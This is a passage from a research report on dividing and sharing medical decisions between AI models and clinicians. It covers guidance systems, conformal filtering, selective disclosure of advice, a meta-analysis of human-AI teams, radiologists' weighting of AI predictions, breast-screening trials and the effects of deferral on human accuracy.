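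Banerjee and colleagues also ran a small test with a pulmonologist who had three years of clinical experience. The doctor assessed guidance from SLOG and the ordinary fine-tuned R2GenCMN for the same 55 X-rays, in random order and without knowing which model had written it. Micro F1 was 31.83% with SLOG and 29.51% with R2GenCMN. The X-rays had 100 labels that the doctor should have marked as present.

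| | Ordinary fine-tuning | SLOG |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked as present | 36 | 46 |
| Missed | 64 | 54 |
| Wrongly marked as present | 108 | 143 |

SLOG's guidance thus led to ten more correct findings and 35 more false alarms. Banerjee and colleagues point out that doctors often consider a false alarm less dangerous than a missed disease, but this depends on the finding and on what happens next. The test involved only one doctor and 55 X-rays, so the figures for single findings are also very uncertain. For an enlarged heart, the 95% interval for F1 with SLOG ran from 23% to 63%. Because the test compared two kinds of guidance, it doesn't show whether a guided doctor does better than the same doctor reading alone, and the case against deferral depends on that comparison.

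### Guidance from a prompt

A large language model can write guidance without expensive fine-tuning. In *MedGellan*, Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2025) prompted a model first with the note that emergency staff wrote when a patient arrived, and then with the radiology report. The model generated an initial hypothesis from the note, revised it using the report, and wrote a summary with rough levels of confidence. The prompt told it not to give a final diagnosis.

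The physician then made the diagnosis from this summary alone, without seeing the note or the report. That might save time, but the physician, who still makes the final decision, can't check the guidance. If the summary leaves out a symptom, she has no way of knowing.

The experiment used four language models to simulate physicians, with data from 1,366 hospital admissions. With guidance, Llama 3 70B had a micro F1 of 0.22 on broad categories of diagnosis, compared with 0.18 when it read the note and the report itself. Recall rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and precision fell from 0.40 to 0.33. But three of the four simulated physicians did worse with the note and the report than with the note alone, which suggests that they were bad at using the report. A real physician would probably use the report better and so gain less from a summary.

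### ConfGuide: a filter and two sides of an argument

Guidance that covers every possible disease can also be tedious to read. Banerjee and colleagues designed ConfGuide to write only about the findings that a first model flags as plausible. That model scores each of 14 labels between 0 and 1 and flags those at or above a threshold. The team set the threshold using *conformal risk control*, which limits the average share of real findings that the model fails to flag.

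The hospital first chooses a cap α on this share, then tries different thresholds on n X-rays with known labels. For each X-ray it works out the share of real findings that the filter would miss. If an X-ray shows four findings and the filter flags three, the share is 0.25. The hospital then takes the highest threshold for which

(sum of the missed shares + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The table shows how this works with nine X-rays and a cap of 0.30.

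| Threshold | Sum of missed shares | (Sum + 1) / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The hospital should use 0.3. A threshold of 0.2 would also stay within the cap but would flag more findings that are not there. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the filter misses everything on the next X-ray. If new X-rays resemble the nine, the expected missed share is at most 0.30. This limit applies to the average over X-rays, so the missed share can be higher for a particular patient or disease.

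A second model, MedGemma 27B, then writes two or three sentences supporting each flagged finding and two or three against it. In one example, the argument for an enlarged heart was that its outline looked wide, and the argument against was that an X-ray taken from the front makes the heart look bigger. The prompt allowed lopsided answers and instructed the model to report when it found no supporting evidence. Banerjee and colleagues hoped that seeing both sides would make doctors less likely to accept a flag without thinking.

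They set the threshold on 202 X-rays and tested the system on 500 others, using two vision-language models to simulate doctors. Both models received the image and judged only the flagged findings, with or without the written arguments.

| Simulated doctor | Micro F1 without arguments | Micro F1 with arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47.07 | 50.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.34 | 48.94 |

Accepting every flag would have given 36.05, so most of the improvement over the filter came from rejecting false flags. Macro F1 rose by less than one point for both simulated doctors, because the arguments helped mainly with common findings.

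The arguments also led the simulated doctors to reject some correct flags. The filter correctly flagged 63 of the 78 cases of oedema, or fluid in the lungs. GPT-4o mini accepted all 63 without the arguments but only 31 with them. The filter also correctly flagged eight of the nine collapsed lungs. Both simulated doctors rejected all eight with the arguments, although Qwen3-VL-8B had accepted two without them. A convincing argument against a correct finding can evidently mislead the reader as much as an incorrect flag can.

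In a pilot, two clinicians made 15 decisions each. The guidance helped them identify some findings but not others, and the sample was too small to support conclusions.

### Findings that never reach the doctor

The filter removed an average of 43% of the findings that were present, just within the 45% cap, and the doctors could not restore them. Across all the images pooled together, it removed about 487 of the 1,392 labels that were present, so even a perfect doctor could not have achieved recall above 65%. It removed 228 of 261 support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but only two of 11 pneumonias.

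A stricter cap would have let more findings through, at the price of longer guidance.

| Cap α | Measured missed share | Average number of labels flagged, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.093 | 11.57 |
| 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.318 | 8.5 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.434 | 7.3 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.498 | 4.5 |

Banerjee and colleagues chose 0.45 because the missed share stayed constant over the widest range of caps at that value, which makes the result less sensitive to noise in the calibration data. This statistical reason has no bearing on how many missed findings patients should have to accept. With a first model this weak, a hospital has to choose between a filter that misses many findings and one that hardly filters anything.

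A hospital could keep the doctor in charge of the whole X-ray by letting her add findings to the list. The cap would then limit only how often a real finding lacks written arguments. She might still look less carefully for anything the machine had not flagged.

### Knowing when to follow the machine

A much simpler form of guidance is a single prediction with a probability, such as "pneumonia, 0.7". The radiologist then has to work out when to follow it, which can be hard even when both she and the model are calibrated. Both were calibrated in the earlier example of 20 X-rays, yet the patient had pneumonia exactly when they disagreed. Among the patients to whom the radiologist gave a probability of 0.6, all those to whom the model gave 0.2 had pneumonia, and none of those to whom it gave 0.6 did. For these patients, she would have had to worry less as the model's probability rose, which few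 people would think to do.

*Human-aligned calibration*, proposed by Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez in 2023, is meant to rule out such situations. Roughly, it requires that among cases about which the person is equally confident, a higher probability from the model never goes with a lower chance of disease. The radiologist can then safely treat a higher number as stronger evidence of disease. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the model separately at each level of her confidence, so that its 0.6 means a 60% chance of pneumonia whether she is nearly sure or undecided. To do this, a hospital would have to record the probabilities she gives without seeing the model's, along with the model's probabilities and the outcomes.

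She would still have to use the numbers sensibly. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of systems that do not depend on this. These systems give the person a set of options and require a choice from it, rather than offering one prediction that the person may ignore.

For an X-ray, the set might contain pneumonia and fluid but not a collapsed lung. Having to choose from the set prevents some of the radiologist's mistakes, but she is always wrong when it omits the correct label. Suppose the set contains the correct label for 95 of 100 X-rays. Unaided, she is right on 78 of those 95 and on two of the other five. If having fewer options raises the 78 to 86, she gains eight correct answers and loses two, so her total rises from 80 to 86. The result would be worse if she often recognised conditions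 that the model excludes, as she might after talking to the patient.

### A wildfire game with restricted choices

Straitouri and colleagues extended this idea to tasks that require a sequence of decisions. They recruited 1,600 people to play ten rounds each of a game in which a fire spreads across a grid of 100 forest tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the score is the number of tiles still healthy at the end. An AI agent, trained by trial and error, rates every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the player may choose only tiles rated within ε of the highest rating.

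If four tiles have scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.70 and 0 and ε is 0.1, the player can choose between the first two. The agent in effect decides everything when ε is 0, and the player can choose any burning tile when ε is 1. The system also adds a small random boost to every score except the highest, so the player's average result changes smoothly as ε changes.

The best results came with ε around 0.1. Restricted players did about 30% better than unrestricted players and 2.3% better than the agent alone, and both differences were statistically significant. The agent was much better than the unrestricted players, so most of the 30% came from keeping people close to its choices. The 2.3% is a better measure of what people contributed, and although small, it shows that people can improve on a stronger machine without judging when to trust it.

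To find a good ε, Straitouri and colleagues proposed an algorithm that divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and tests the middle of each. It drops the intervals with clearly worse results, halves the rest and repeats. Dropping a whole interval is safe because results change smoothly with ε, so a value close to a bad one cannot be very good. In simulations with the players' data, the algorithm found a good ε in fewer rounds than testing 100 intervals equally often. With enough testing, the average result should be at least as good as either party's alone, since the two ends of the range correspond to each party deciding alone.

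All of this work uses one ε for every situation in a simple game. In a hospital, a set with only one diagnosis would leave the radiologist nothing to decide, and a set without the correct diagnosis would prevent her from choosing it even when she is certain. Such a system would probably need an override to meet the EU's oversight rules, but then she would again have to decide when to trust the machine.

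### When to show advice at all

Advice can also make decisions worse, so it may be better to show it only on some cases. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, call this *selective disclosure*. A person decides every case, and a policy chooses when that person sees the additional information. The *value of information* for a case x is

(expected loss without the information) − (expected loss with it)

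Here the term means how much the machine's information improves the person's decision, whereas Wilder and colleagues used it for how much a person's answer improves a machine's prediction.

As in triage and Learning to Ask, the best policy is a threshold rule. Here the threshold applies to the value of information, and the rule now compares the same kind of decision maker with and without help.

Giacchetta and colleagues estimate the two losses separately for each label, because people confuse some labels more than others and advice may reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 30% of pneumonias and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without pneumonia. With the model's advice, she misses 15% and raises a false alarm for 20%. The table shows her chance of an error on each of two X-rays.

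| Chance of pneumonia | Without advice | With advice | Value of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.240 | 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.165 | 0.075 |
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.120 | 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.195 | −0.075 |

The hospital should show her the advice on the first X-ray and hide it on the second. If it showed the advice on both, the benefit and the harm would cancel out.

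The value of information is a causal effect because it compares what a person does after seeing the information with what the same person would have done without it, and nobody can observe both. Old records can also be misleading. Suppose radiologists open the model's output only for difficult images, and err on 20% of those images and 10% of the others. The output would look harmful even if they would have erred on 30% of the difficult images without it. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore use data in which different people decide the same case with and without the information. They assume, among other things, that the two groups are interchangeable. The resulting policy suits an average member of the group and may not suit a particular radiologist.

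Estimation errors can make the policy worse than never showing advice. If the policy shows advice in a share b of cases, uses a threshold of 0, and has a root-mean-square error of e in its estimated values, this increase in loss is at most e√b. For example, when e is 0.10 and b is 0.25, the loss increases by at most 0.05.

When people classified 1,000 emails as legitimate or fraudulent, they were right about 79% of the time without a model's prediction and 76% with it. Accuracy rose to about 81% with a policy that chose when to show the prediction and could show it on roughly 30% of the emails. Showing it on the emails a classifier was least certain about never beat showing no predictions, because the advice doesn't necessarily help on difficult emails.

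On the noisy photographs of ImageNet-16H, selective disclosure was only slightly better than always showing the advice. The advice was a set of likely labels, designed to contain the correct one about 95% of the time. People were right on about 77% of the photographs without the sets and 85% with them, although these figures come from separate experiments. Selective disclosure reached 86%, but only by showing the sets on about 90% of the photographs. Selective disclosure is therefore most useful where advice often does harm.

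### Advice that people did not request

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two user studies with 545 people in total, one on the emails and one on the photographs. Each person classified 20 items and could get advice on at most 6 or 14 of them, depending on the group. In half of the groups, the learned policy chose when to show the advice, and in the others people could request it.

| | Emails | Photographs |
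|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people requested advice | 83% | 77% |
| Accuracy when the policy chose | 82% | 80% |
| Advice followed when people requested it | 96% | 93% |
| Advice followed when the policy chose | 85% | 91% |

The policy did significantly better than people's own requests on the photographs, but the difference on the emails could easily be due to chance. On the emails, people were significantly less likely to follow advice they had not requested. On the photographs, where following the advice meant choosing any label in the set, there was no significant difference.

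This might explain why the policy did not help with the emails. Psychologists have found that people value outcomes they brought about themselves more than similar outcomes that come from someone else. But people probably request advice when they are unsure, which would make them more willing to follow it anyway. The studies were not designed to separate these explanations.

Giacchetta and colleagues also calculated how accurate decisions would have been if the model's prediction had replaced the person's answer whenever the policy showed it, which would be a form of delegation. Accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82% on the emails, a significant difference, and 82% instead of 80% on the photographs, which was not quite significant. Leaving the final decision to people therefore seems to have lowered accuracy somewhat on the emails, even with a policy that chose the right moments to advise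 them.

People may also need different kinds of help. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents Modiste, a tool that learns which form of support works best for each decision maker. It tries different forms as the person works and estimates how often that person errs with each.

### Choosing an expert and what to show them

A hospital with several radiologists can choose both who reads an X-ray and what that person sees. Montreuil and colleagues' system for expert-conditional advice, described earlier, needs an error estimate for every combination of expert and source.

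The number of combinations grows quickly. Three radiologists, each given one of four sources or none, make 15. Buying every source for every training case would be expensive, so Montreuil and colleagues use the answers that one expert, the *reference*, gives without additional information. These answers are available for every case.

In their example, the reference is wrong on 20% of cases. Another expert with a certain source is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, so the expert's overall error rate with that source is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. If the hospital has bought the source for only a quarter of its training cases, the 10% and the 60% must be estimated from that quarter, but the reference's 20% can be estimated from all the cases. With many cases, this reduces the variance of the overall error estimate by about 19% compared with using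 the quarter alone. The reduction is larger when the two experts' errors are more closely related, and it was 47.5% in one simulation.

The gains in the full experiments were modest. On a fact-checking task, the average loss including fees was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a method that learns a separate score for each combination. On fraud detection, the loss was 0.253, compared with 0.258.

The experts in these tests were all models, whereas a radiologist's first reading of an X-ray could influence her later readings of it. A hospital could show her each option on different X-rays, but it would then need many more readings from her. Selective disclosure avoids this problem by averaging over people, but a hospital can't do that if it wants to learn which radiologist benefits from which source.

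This design also combines guidance with deferral. If all the experts are people, a person decides every case, with whatever information the system has chosen. If one expert is a model, as in ordinary learning to defer, that model may decide some cases alone.

### Who decides, and how much time it takes

The designs differ most in how much the machine settles before a person sees the case.

| Design | Who decides | What the person sees | Human time on new cases |
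|---|---|---|---|
| SLOG | Person | Image and written report | Every case |
| MedGellan | Person | Written summary only | Every case, without reading the record |
| ConfGuide | Person for flagged findings, model for the rest | Image and arguments about flagged findings | Every case |
| Human-aligned calibration | Person | Case and the model's probability | Every case |
| Restricted options | Person, within the set | Case and permitted options | Every case with more than one option |
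| Selective disclosure | Person | Case, sometimes with advice | Every case |
| Expert-conditional advice | Chosen expert | Case and at most one source | One expert per case |

Nearly all of these methods need a person on every case, so they save time only if guidance makes each decision faster. In the example with two kinds of X-ray, deferral left the radiologist with half the images. If she decided every case, she would have to read each image in half the time to match that workload. ConfGuide could easily slow her down instead. It flagged an average of 7.3 labels per X-ray, and with two or three sentences for each label and two or three against, she would have to read roughly 30 to 45 sentences before deciding.

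The designs also need different amounts of human work in advance. MedGellan needs none, and ConfGuide needs a few hundred X-rays with known labels. SLOG needs ratings of decisions that people made with its guidance, and selective disclosure needs at least two people's decisions on every training case. MedGellan and ConfGuide need less of this work, but setting them up produces no evidence about how their guidance affects a doctor's decisions. A hospital that chose either one would still have to test this with its own doctors.

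## Experiments with people: dividing cases and sharing them

People do not combine evidence the way a formula does, so a doctor who sees a model's output may do worse than the calculations for an ideal team suggest. Many experiments have measured how people perform with an AI's help. In most, every participant sees the AI's output before deciding, so these experiments test assistance.

### The average result of 106 experiments

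*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were not generative. The paper reports 370 comparisons from these experiments as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

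People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would be at about the 74th percentile of people working alone. But teams did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores. Vaccaro and colleagues use "synergy" for a gain over both parties, which this report has been calling complementarity.

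The average hides large differences between experiments.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better party (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 |
| Human better than AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 |

The gain on tasks that involved creating content was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly different from the loss on tasks that involved choosing among options. Diagnosing from an X-ray is a task of choosing among options.

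One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which fits these results but was not tested by them.

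Using the higher of two measured averages as the baseline makes it slightly too high, because chance tends to inflate the higher average. This bias cannot explain why the result depended so strongly on whether the human or the AI was better.

The larger limitation for a hospital choosing between designs is that in more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average g was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis therefore shows that assistance usually performs worse than giving the whole job to the better party, but it provides almost no evidence about dividing the job.

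### An update for generative AI

Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with a system that updates as new papers appear. AI agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra searched for studies, read them and extracted the results. The run of October 26, 2026 covered 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them from the earlier analysis.

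People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those the team again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Without eight outlying experiments, that effect was −0.20. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the AI systems in it are probably well behind current ones.

Teams did better when people and AI divided the labour, but this doesn't necessarily favour delegation, because *AutoAnalysis* counts handling different sub-tasks as a division of labour. If a model measures a shadow and a radiologist interprets the measurement, they have divided the labour but still decided on the X-ray together. The finding is also exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with divided labour may differ from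 the others in other ways. The AI agents may also have made mistakes. A checking agent based on Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with 83% of a sample of decisions on which papers to include, and the disagreements arose where it could not open the full text.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians could have gained 18 points by adopting its answers.

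### Radiologists with and without a model's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to find out what people do wrong with the advice, which such trials do not show. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that takes only the image as input and gives a probability for each of several findings.

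Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The radiologists reported a probability for each finding and recommended whether to follow it up.

Three versions of the experiment dealt with different problems:

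- 159 radiologists read 15 patients under each of the four conditions and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The second and third versions show how the same person's answer about the same patient changed with the AI's prediction. Accuracy here means agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, because no definitive test exists for most of these findings.

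The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The area under its ROC curve, the measure used earlier for CheXpert, was 0.85. The best combination of its predictions with the radiologists' would have reached 0.88.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their answers 18% closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. Sharing a case should help most in that situation.

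The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Help from the AI improved the radiologists' answers when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, but made them worse when that probability was in the middle of the range or when the radiologists had already been confident that the finding was absent. Somebody who used the evidence correctly would not lose accuracy in either of these last two situations, because they could safely ignore uninformative advice.

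### How the radiologists weighed the AI

Agarwal and colleagues fitted the answers to a modified version of Bayes' rule:

reported odds = (odds from her own reading)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have both exponents equal to 1, but the estimates were 0.88 for d and only 0.26 for b. For example, if the AI's prediction should multiply the odds of disease by 10, the radiologists would multiply them by about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias.

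They proved that a radiologist who only underweighted the AI's prediction would adjust her assessment too little but in the right direction, so the AI could only help her. The harm arose because radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia. After reading an X-ray, a radiologist puts the chance at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Compared with the 10% base rate, the AI's 30% looks like evidence for pneumonia, since it raises the odds by a factor of 3.9. If she applies an exponent of 0.26 to that factor, she multiplies her own odds by 1.4 and reports 59%. But she has already used most of the information the AI used. Among patients she rates at 50%, an AI score of 30% may be a sign against pneumonia. If, say, 40% of the patients with both ratings have it, she should have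 lowered her estimate instead of raising it.

In 22.5% of the readings, the radiologists updated in the wrong direction like this, and the AI's help increased their average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, they updated in the right direction without overshooting, and the error fell by 0.095. In the rest, they could overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these changes almost cancel out.

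This is correlation neglect, although the radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. A model in which they ignored the overlap fit their answers better than models in which they allowed for it. Individuals varied, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's help.

### Why they favoured giving cases to one party

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best use of the AI, given how people had behaved. For each probability the AI might report, a policy could leave the decision to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction. A radiologist cost $10 per patient with or without the prediction, because seeing it saved no reading time and slowed the radiologists by about 4%.

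This left few cases worth sharing between radiologists and the AI. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its help made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was even more accurate and took none of their time. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without its prediction.

For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the best policy left almost every case to the AI if a missed finding cost less than $100. When the cost was high enough, radiologists took part in 51% of the cases, and in most of those they worked without the AI. The most accurate policy led to better decisions than having an unassisted radiologist read every case, and it saved $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

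The best way to assign cases would be different if the radiologist combined the evidence correctly. If a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of the cases and such a radiologist would decide the rest with the AI's help. The argument for dividing cases therefore depends on mistakes people make in using advice, which better training might reduce.

The calculation also leaves out combining the two answers with a formula. The radiologists' unassisted readings contained information that the AI's predictions did not, and a formula could have used it without asking the radiologists to judge how much their information overlapped with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues left this for later work because radiologists might report different probabilities if they knew that a formula would adjust their answers.

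No one carried out the policy, either. The radiologists had read a mixture of easy and hard cases, and the calculation assumes they would read just as well if they received only the cases the AI was unsure about. A model newer than CheXpert would also change the figures, particularly if it could read the clinical history.

### Separate roles in radiology

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol drew a practical conclusion in a 2025 editorial for the journal *Radiology*. They argued that hospitals should stop treating AI mainly as an assistant and give it and the radiologist separate roles. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the society that publishes the journal, they described three arrangements:

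- The AI goes first, for example by preparing a summary of the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital allocates cases by complexity, giving some to the AI, some to the radiologist and the rest to both.

Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes the scientists as wanting to avoid "merging efforts into a single, integrated process" because it can lead radiologists to ignore good advice and over-rely on bad advice. They cite evidence that radiologists make both errors.

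An AI and a radiologist can have separate roles and still share responsibility for a decision. In the first arrangement, the AI's summary influences the radiologist's decision on every case, so the decision is joint. Only the third arrangement resembles learning to defer, though it still assigns some cases to both the AI and the radiologist. One of Rajpurkar and Topol's examples is an AI that clears normal X-rays and passes the abnormal ones to a radiologist. They recommend pilot programmes to test all three arrangements in hospitals.

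### What the screening trials tested

The largest trial of a redesigned workflow was in breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, 105,934 women received either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with the AI software Transpara. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 1.7 of the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

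The AI therefore decided how many people read a mammogram but never decided a case alone. Calling this triage may lead readers to confuse it with algorithmic triage, where the model decides the cases that are not sent to people.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
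| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reading work fell by 44%, from two readings per mammogram to the equivalent of about 1.1. *Interval cancers* are found between screening rounds, so they include cancers that screening missed. The difference in the rate of interval cancers could be due to chance, but the final analysis showed that the new workflow was not meaningfully worse. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and that finding them was probably a real benefit. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

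MASAI is good evidence for a workflow in which the AI both allocates readers and helps them with each reading. It cannot show how much each part contributed, because the women in the AI group received both. Separating the two effects would require a trial with the same allocation of readers but no AI marks or scores on the screen.

Its success is also weak evidence that the AI could safely clear mammograms alone. In a retrospective comparison of Transpara's versions, version 1.7 gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. A programme that let the software clear every mammogram scoring below 10 would have missed the other 12.9%. With version 2.1, it would have missed 6.5%.

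ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study, used the AI as a third reader. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a fixed threshold, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. The study found this workflow better than conventional reading. It prevents the AI from anchoring the radiologists' first judgements, but it adds to their work.

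Other medical trials cover the two extremes of AI assisting a doctor and AI diagnosing on its own. In colonoscopy, software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the patient. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 685 patients, this raised the share found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. At the other extreme, an autonomous system tested 900 people for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

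| Study | What the AI did | What people did | Cases the AI decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Set the number of readers and gave decision support | One or two radiologists read each mammogram | None |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Sent high-risk mammograms to a meeting | Two radiologists read each mammogram without the AI's result | None |
| Colonoscopy trials | Marked possible growths | A doctor examined every patient | None |
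| Diabetic eye screening | Diagnosed from images | No specialist review | All |

None of these studies split the cases between a person and a machine. The colonoscopy results are a clear success for sharing. A mark on the screen shows the doctor where to look, so she can check the advice quickly, whereas a probability of 0.3 for pneumonia gives a radiologist nothing specific to inspect.

### A test of divided decisions

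In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) tested dividing decisions between humans and AI in an experiment with 800 people. Participants assigned patients to appointments at a fictional hospital, trying to choose times the patients would keep. Each task had 20 patients and ten time slots with two places each.

Their system, CoMatch, makes the assignments it is most confident about and leaves b patients to the person, who does not see the assignments already made. It finds the best b by trying different values and increasingly choosing those that have worked well. Since b can range from 0 (the algorithm alone) to 20 (the person alone), the best value cannot do worse on average than either. In the experiment, the divided decisions were better than those made by the algorithm alone or the person alone.

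The set-up favoured this result because the researchers gave participants accurate information about how likely each patient was to attend, and gave the algorithm a less accurate version. Participants also had only two minutes per task, so part of the benefit may have come from having fewer patients to place. The experiment did not test sharing under the same conditions, since no group saw the algorithm's suggestions and then made all the assignments.

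### What to tell people when a model defers

A person who receives deferred cases knows less about the situation than the designer does. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues used wildlife conservation data and varied whether participants knew that the model had deferred a case and whether they saw its prediction. Telling people that the model had deferred, without showing them its prediction, significantly improved their accuracy.

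Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) note in *Too Much of the Same* that revealing the prediction in the experiment caused anchoring. Anchoring is especially harmful on deferred cases, because a model that defers when its confidence is low is wrong more often than usual on those cases. Showing a radiologist the classifier's score with a deferred X-ray could therefore make the radiologist less accurate.

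In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that giving people more time made them less anchored to the AI's prediction. In a second experiment, people had more time for cases on which the AI was unsure, together with an explanation. Their decisions improved when the AI had low confidence and was wrong. A team with a fixed number of hours might need to make up for this extra time by spending less on the cases where the AI is confident, or by leaving those cases to the AI.

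General instruction about AI may not be enough to protect people from its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. In a mammography experiment, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. There is also some evidence that help from AI can erode skills. After doctors had used AI routinely in colonoscopy, they found an adenoma in 22.4% of patients when working without it, down from 28.4% before. That before-and-after comparison had no random assignment, so something else may have caused the fall.

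### When the deferred cases are too similar

Strict separation prevents anchoring on the model's answers, but it still changes which cases the person sees. Pesenti and colleagues showed that deferral methods tend to send people cases from whichever class was rare in training, because the classifier's predictions for those cases are less certain. In one set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three methods each deferred 10% of the test images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

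The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies, all of which a deferral method had passed to humans, as smooth or not smooth. Half the images were smooth for one group, while 90% belonged to one class for the other two groups. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

People did worse on the class that made up most of their set. They correctly classified 72% of smooth galaxies in the balanced group, 62% when nearly all the images were smooth, and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare.

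This is the reverse of the *prevalence effect*, in which people searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage, often miss it. Pesenti and colleagues think participants expected a more even mix of answers and began to doubt a long run of the same one. In the lopsided groups, people who changed their answer after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. Students show a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests when the correct answer is "B" many times in a row.

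The result matters because the deferral rule relies on an estimate of the person's accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 67% of smooth galaxies, and people were right on 72% when the team collected its data. The rule will send those images to people. If people then see almost nothing else and their accuracy drops to 62%, the team would have done better to leave the images with the model.

Real systems may not create such extreme sets. The 90% figure matched what happened after the researchers deliberately unbalanced the training data. In the X-ray collection, if collapsed lungs are as rare as in training, deferring 40% of those among 10,000 images would put about 130 in a set of 1,000, so the radiologist would still see mostly lungs that had not collapsed. The participants were also volunteers on an online platform, not experts. Telling them that the set might be uneven could reduce the effect,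 but the study did not test this.

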